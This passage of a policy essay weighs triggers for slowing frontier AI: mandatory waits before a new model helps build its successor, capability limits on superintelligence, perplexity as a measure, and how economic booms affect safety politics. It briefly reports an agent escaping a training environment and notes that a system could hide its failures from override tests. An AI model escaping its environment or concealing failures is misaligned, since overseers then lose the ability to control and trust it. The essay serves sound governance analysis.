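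The consequences of meeting the threshold are also modest. Zinner describes plans to record all critical AI development work, search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI, and test models' alignment more systematically. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. Meeting the threshold therefore doesn't require the company to slow down. Its main effect so far has been to give investors and the public information that they couldn't get from US growth figures, which were still ordinary.

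### Waiting before a new model builds the next one

Three weeks after the declaration, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for laws requiring a company that trained a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve future ones. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic would meanwhile try a 14-day wait of its own.

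The trigger here is the completion of a better model. Nobody has to show that the model is dangerous, so the wait could protect people even when the tests are poor. The wait would also give evaluators time to find problems before the model influenced its successors.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that people are six generations of models away from losing control and that no progress happens during each wait. Even on these assumptions, which he considers generous, Anthropic would delay disaster by only 6 × 14 = 84 days.

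The true delay would be shorter because research continues during the wait with the previous model. If a new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *w* days delays progress by

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

Suppose each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5). A 14-day wait then delays research by about 4.7 days per generation, or 28 days over six generations. A 75-day wait delays it by 25 days per generation, or about five months over six.

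These invented figures come close to the results of the AI Futures Project's much more detailed model. Lifland estimates how long waits would delay AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |

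These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Companies could avoid the wait by arguing that a new version was not "significantly" better. Anthropic delayed a large training run by six weeks while continuing its other research, and the model's estimate of the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is only two or three days.

Lifland welcomes waiting periods but wants longer ones. The group would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, and to pause that research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland thinks making them that small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer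 than America's lead over China. If Lifland is right, a wait of two or three months would be useful mainly as practice.

Computing caps also have definitional problems, because a company could relabel work on better models as product development or safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* that counting everything AI companies do would be simple and hard to evade. But it would also restrict safety research and outside access to models, so they propose a narrower definition that still errs on the side of counting too much. They are right to err in this direction, because restricting some harmless research is much less bad than missing the work that leads to a loss of control. The broader trigger is better in the invented example for the same reason.

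### Limits on superhuman AI

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman make the more ambitious proposal that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company could pass each limit only by showing that it had enough safeguards, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

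This usefully combines two kinds of trigger, neither of which depends on growth or unemployment. The company must stop when its AI reaches a certain level of capability, and it can continue once it shows that its oversight works. Because the burden of proof is on the company, regulators don't have to wait for an incident as proof that oversight has failed.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before.

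Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan sees serious problems with using such a score as a limit. The score describes a model after its first stage of training and ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit based on it would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable. Companies could also game the limit, or respond to it by doing more reinforcement learning.

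These objections seem to rule out using perplexity alone. A company could stay just above the limit and still make its agents far better at breaking into computers. Perplexity is also a poor measure of how AI compares with people, because language models became better than people at predicting text long before they could do most jobs. It might still be worth including among several measures, since a company would find it hard to make a big advance in the first stage of training without changing perplexity. Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity along with other measurements.

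Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, companies would only be promising to have a trigger. OpenAI has at least acted on evidence about control before. After an agent escaped from a training environment, the company suspended the training and testing of its strongest models in September, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". Its main argument for shared limits is that a cautious company would otherwise fall behind.

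### When growth bears on safety rules

The best argument for linking growth to safety is political, because a boom gives more people a reason to oppose rules that might slow AI down. Investors already have such a reason. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in November, Anthropic was preparing a share sale that could be the largest ever. A government that paid for pensions with taxes on AI would have a similar interest in letting development continue.

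Economic support could widen this opposition. Anthropic suggests that the public investment accounts could include shares in AI companies, and OpenAI wants a national fund that gives every citizen a share of AI-driven growth. If every voter had $20,000 of AI shares and a six-month halt cut their price by a quarter, each would lose $5,000 to a safety measure whose benefit was that a disaster didn't happen. Taxes on AI use would create the same conflict for the government, because slowing AI would reduce the money available for benefits.

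Governments could reduce the conflict by spreading the accounts' money across the whole economy, or by building reserves to cover benefits during a halt. But the simplest answer is to pass safety laws before the boom. The laws could then take effect when a model reached a given capability, without another vote when opposition was strongest.

This argument has limits, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect richer societies to spend more on safety, and a boom that put many people out of work could make AI unpopular. But public anger about jobs might produce rules that don't reduce the risk of losing control. In the invented example, a law that kept AI out of most industries made explosive growth much less likely but left the chance of losing control unchanged. The displacement rules at Anthropic's second level could have the same weakness if they slowed the use of AI in offices and factories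 but not in AI laboratories.

So growth is a reason to pass safety laws early, but a poor signal for when to apply them. It could still justify an inspection, because a boom is evidence of rapid AI progress. If output suddenly grew 10 percent and no AI company had reported a major advance, regulators would have good reason to ask what the companies were doing.

### Matching responses to triggers

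A government could assign its responses as follows:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| High unemployment, falling wages or a falling labour share | Longer benefits, retraining, and a shift of taxes from wages to capital |
| A very large training run, or AI that speeds up AI research | Independent evaluation, stronger security, and a wait before the model helps build others |
| A serious incident, or a failed test of whether people can override a system | Withdrawal of that system's permissions, an investigation, and a return to human operation where possible |
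| Rapid AI progress of any kind | Better statistics, more expert staff, faster benefit systems, and drills for switching AI off |

The last row lists measures that suit both outcomes. In the example, rapid progress occurs in 93 percent of the worlds with explosive growth and 90 percent of those where people lose control. But 56 percent of the worlds with rapid progress have neither outcome, so a shared response should consist of preparations that are cheap or would be useful even then. Anthropic recommends two such preparations, better labour statistics and a small government unit to track AI's economic effects. The same unit could receive incident reports and the results of override tests, provided it published them separately from the economic figures.

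People who worry about loss of control also have reason to watch labour's share of income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes. A fall in wages from 60 to 20 percent of national income would be a reason to check whether voters could still change policy, even if no AI system had misbehaved, but it would be a poor reason to switch off a particular model.

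Each trigger also needs a rule for when its measures end. Extended unemployment benefits can end when people find work, and officials can restart them if they stop too soon. Safety restrictions should end only after people have shown that their oversight works, for example by passing several unannounced override tests that outsiders chose and ran. A year without reported failures isn't enough, because a system that had learned to hide its failures would leave the same record as one that had none.
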